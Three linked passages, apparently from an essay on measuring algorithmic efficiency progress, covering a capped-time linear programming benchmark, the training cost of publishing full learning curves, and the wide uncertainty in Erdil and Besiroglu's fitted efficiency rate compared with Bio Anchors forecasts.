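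Hernandez and Brown describe a linear programming benchmark by Robert Bixby that offers a way to include targets that old methods never reach. It adds up the time a program takes to solve 1,892 problems of varying difficulty, counting 30,000 seconds for any problem that takes longer. Progress on this measure was unusually smooth, which Hernandez and Brown attribute partly to the mixture of easy and hard problems. A similar limit on compute would allow a comparison at 85% to include AlexNet. But the limit makes weak methods look better than they are, and Hernandez and Brown expect the overall speed-up to be sensitive to where it is set.

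Publishing the whole learning curve lets readers choose their own target and shows where networks plateau or their curves cross. Hernandez and Brown point out that every experiment already generates such a curve. But one long run is a poor guide to short ones, so a fair comparison needs a separate run for each budget. Runs of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs add up to 150 epochs, about 1.7 times as much training as a single 90-epoch run, before any repeats to average out noise. Older networks also need retraining unless their designers saved the curves. The resulting graph still doesn't give forecasters a rate to put into a model.

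A fitted rate with its interval is easier for forecasters to use. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research criticised Bio Anchors for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values rather than as distributions that change over time. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval could serve as such a distribution, but over ten years it spans efficiency gains from 26-fold to 15 billion-fold. Even that range excludes the 16-fold gain implied by Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time. Estimating the rate takes more than a hundred models, and the interval covers only the uncertainty within one equation. If algorithms save more at larger scales, that equation has the wrong form, and the true rate for a given target could lie outside the interval.
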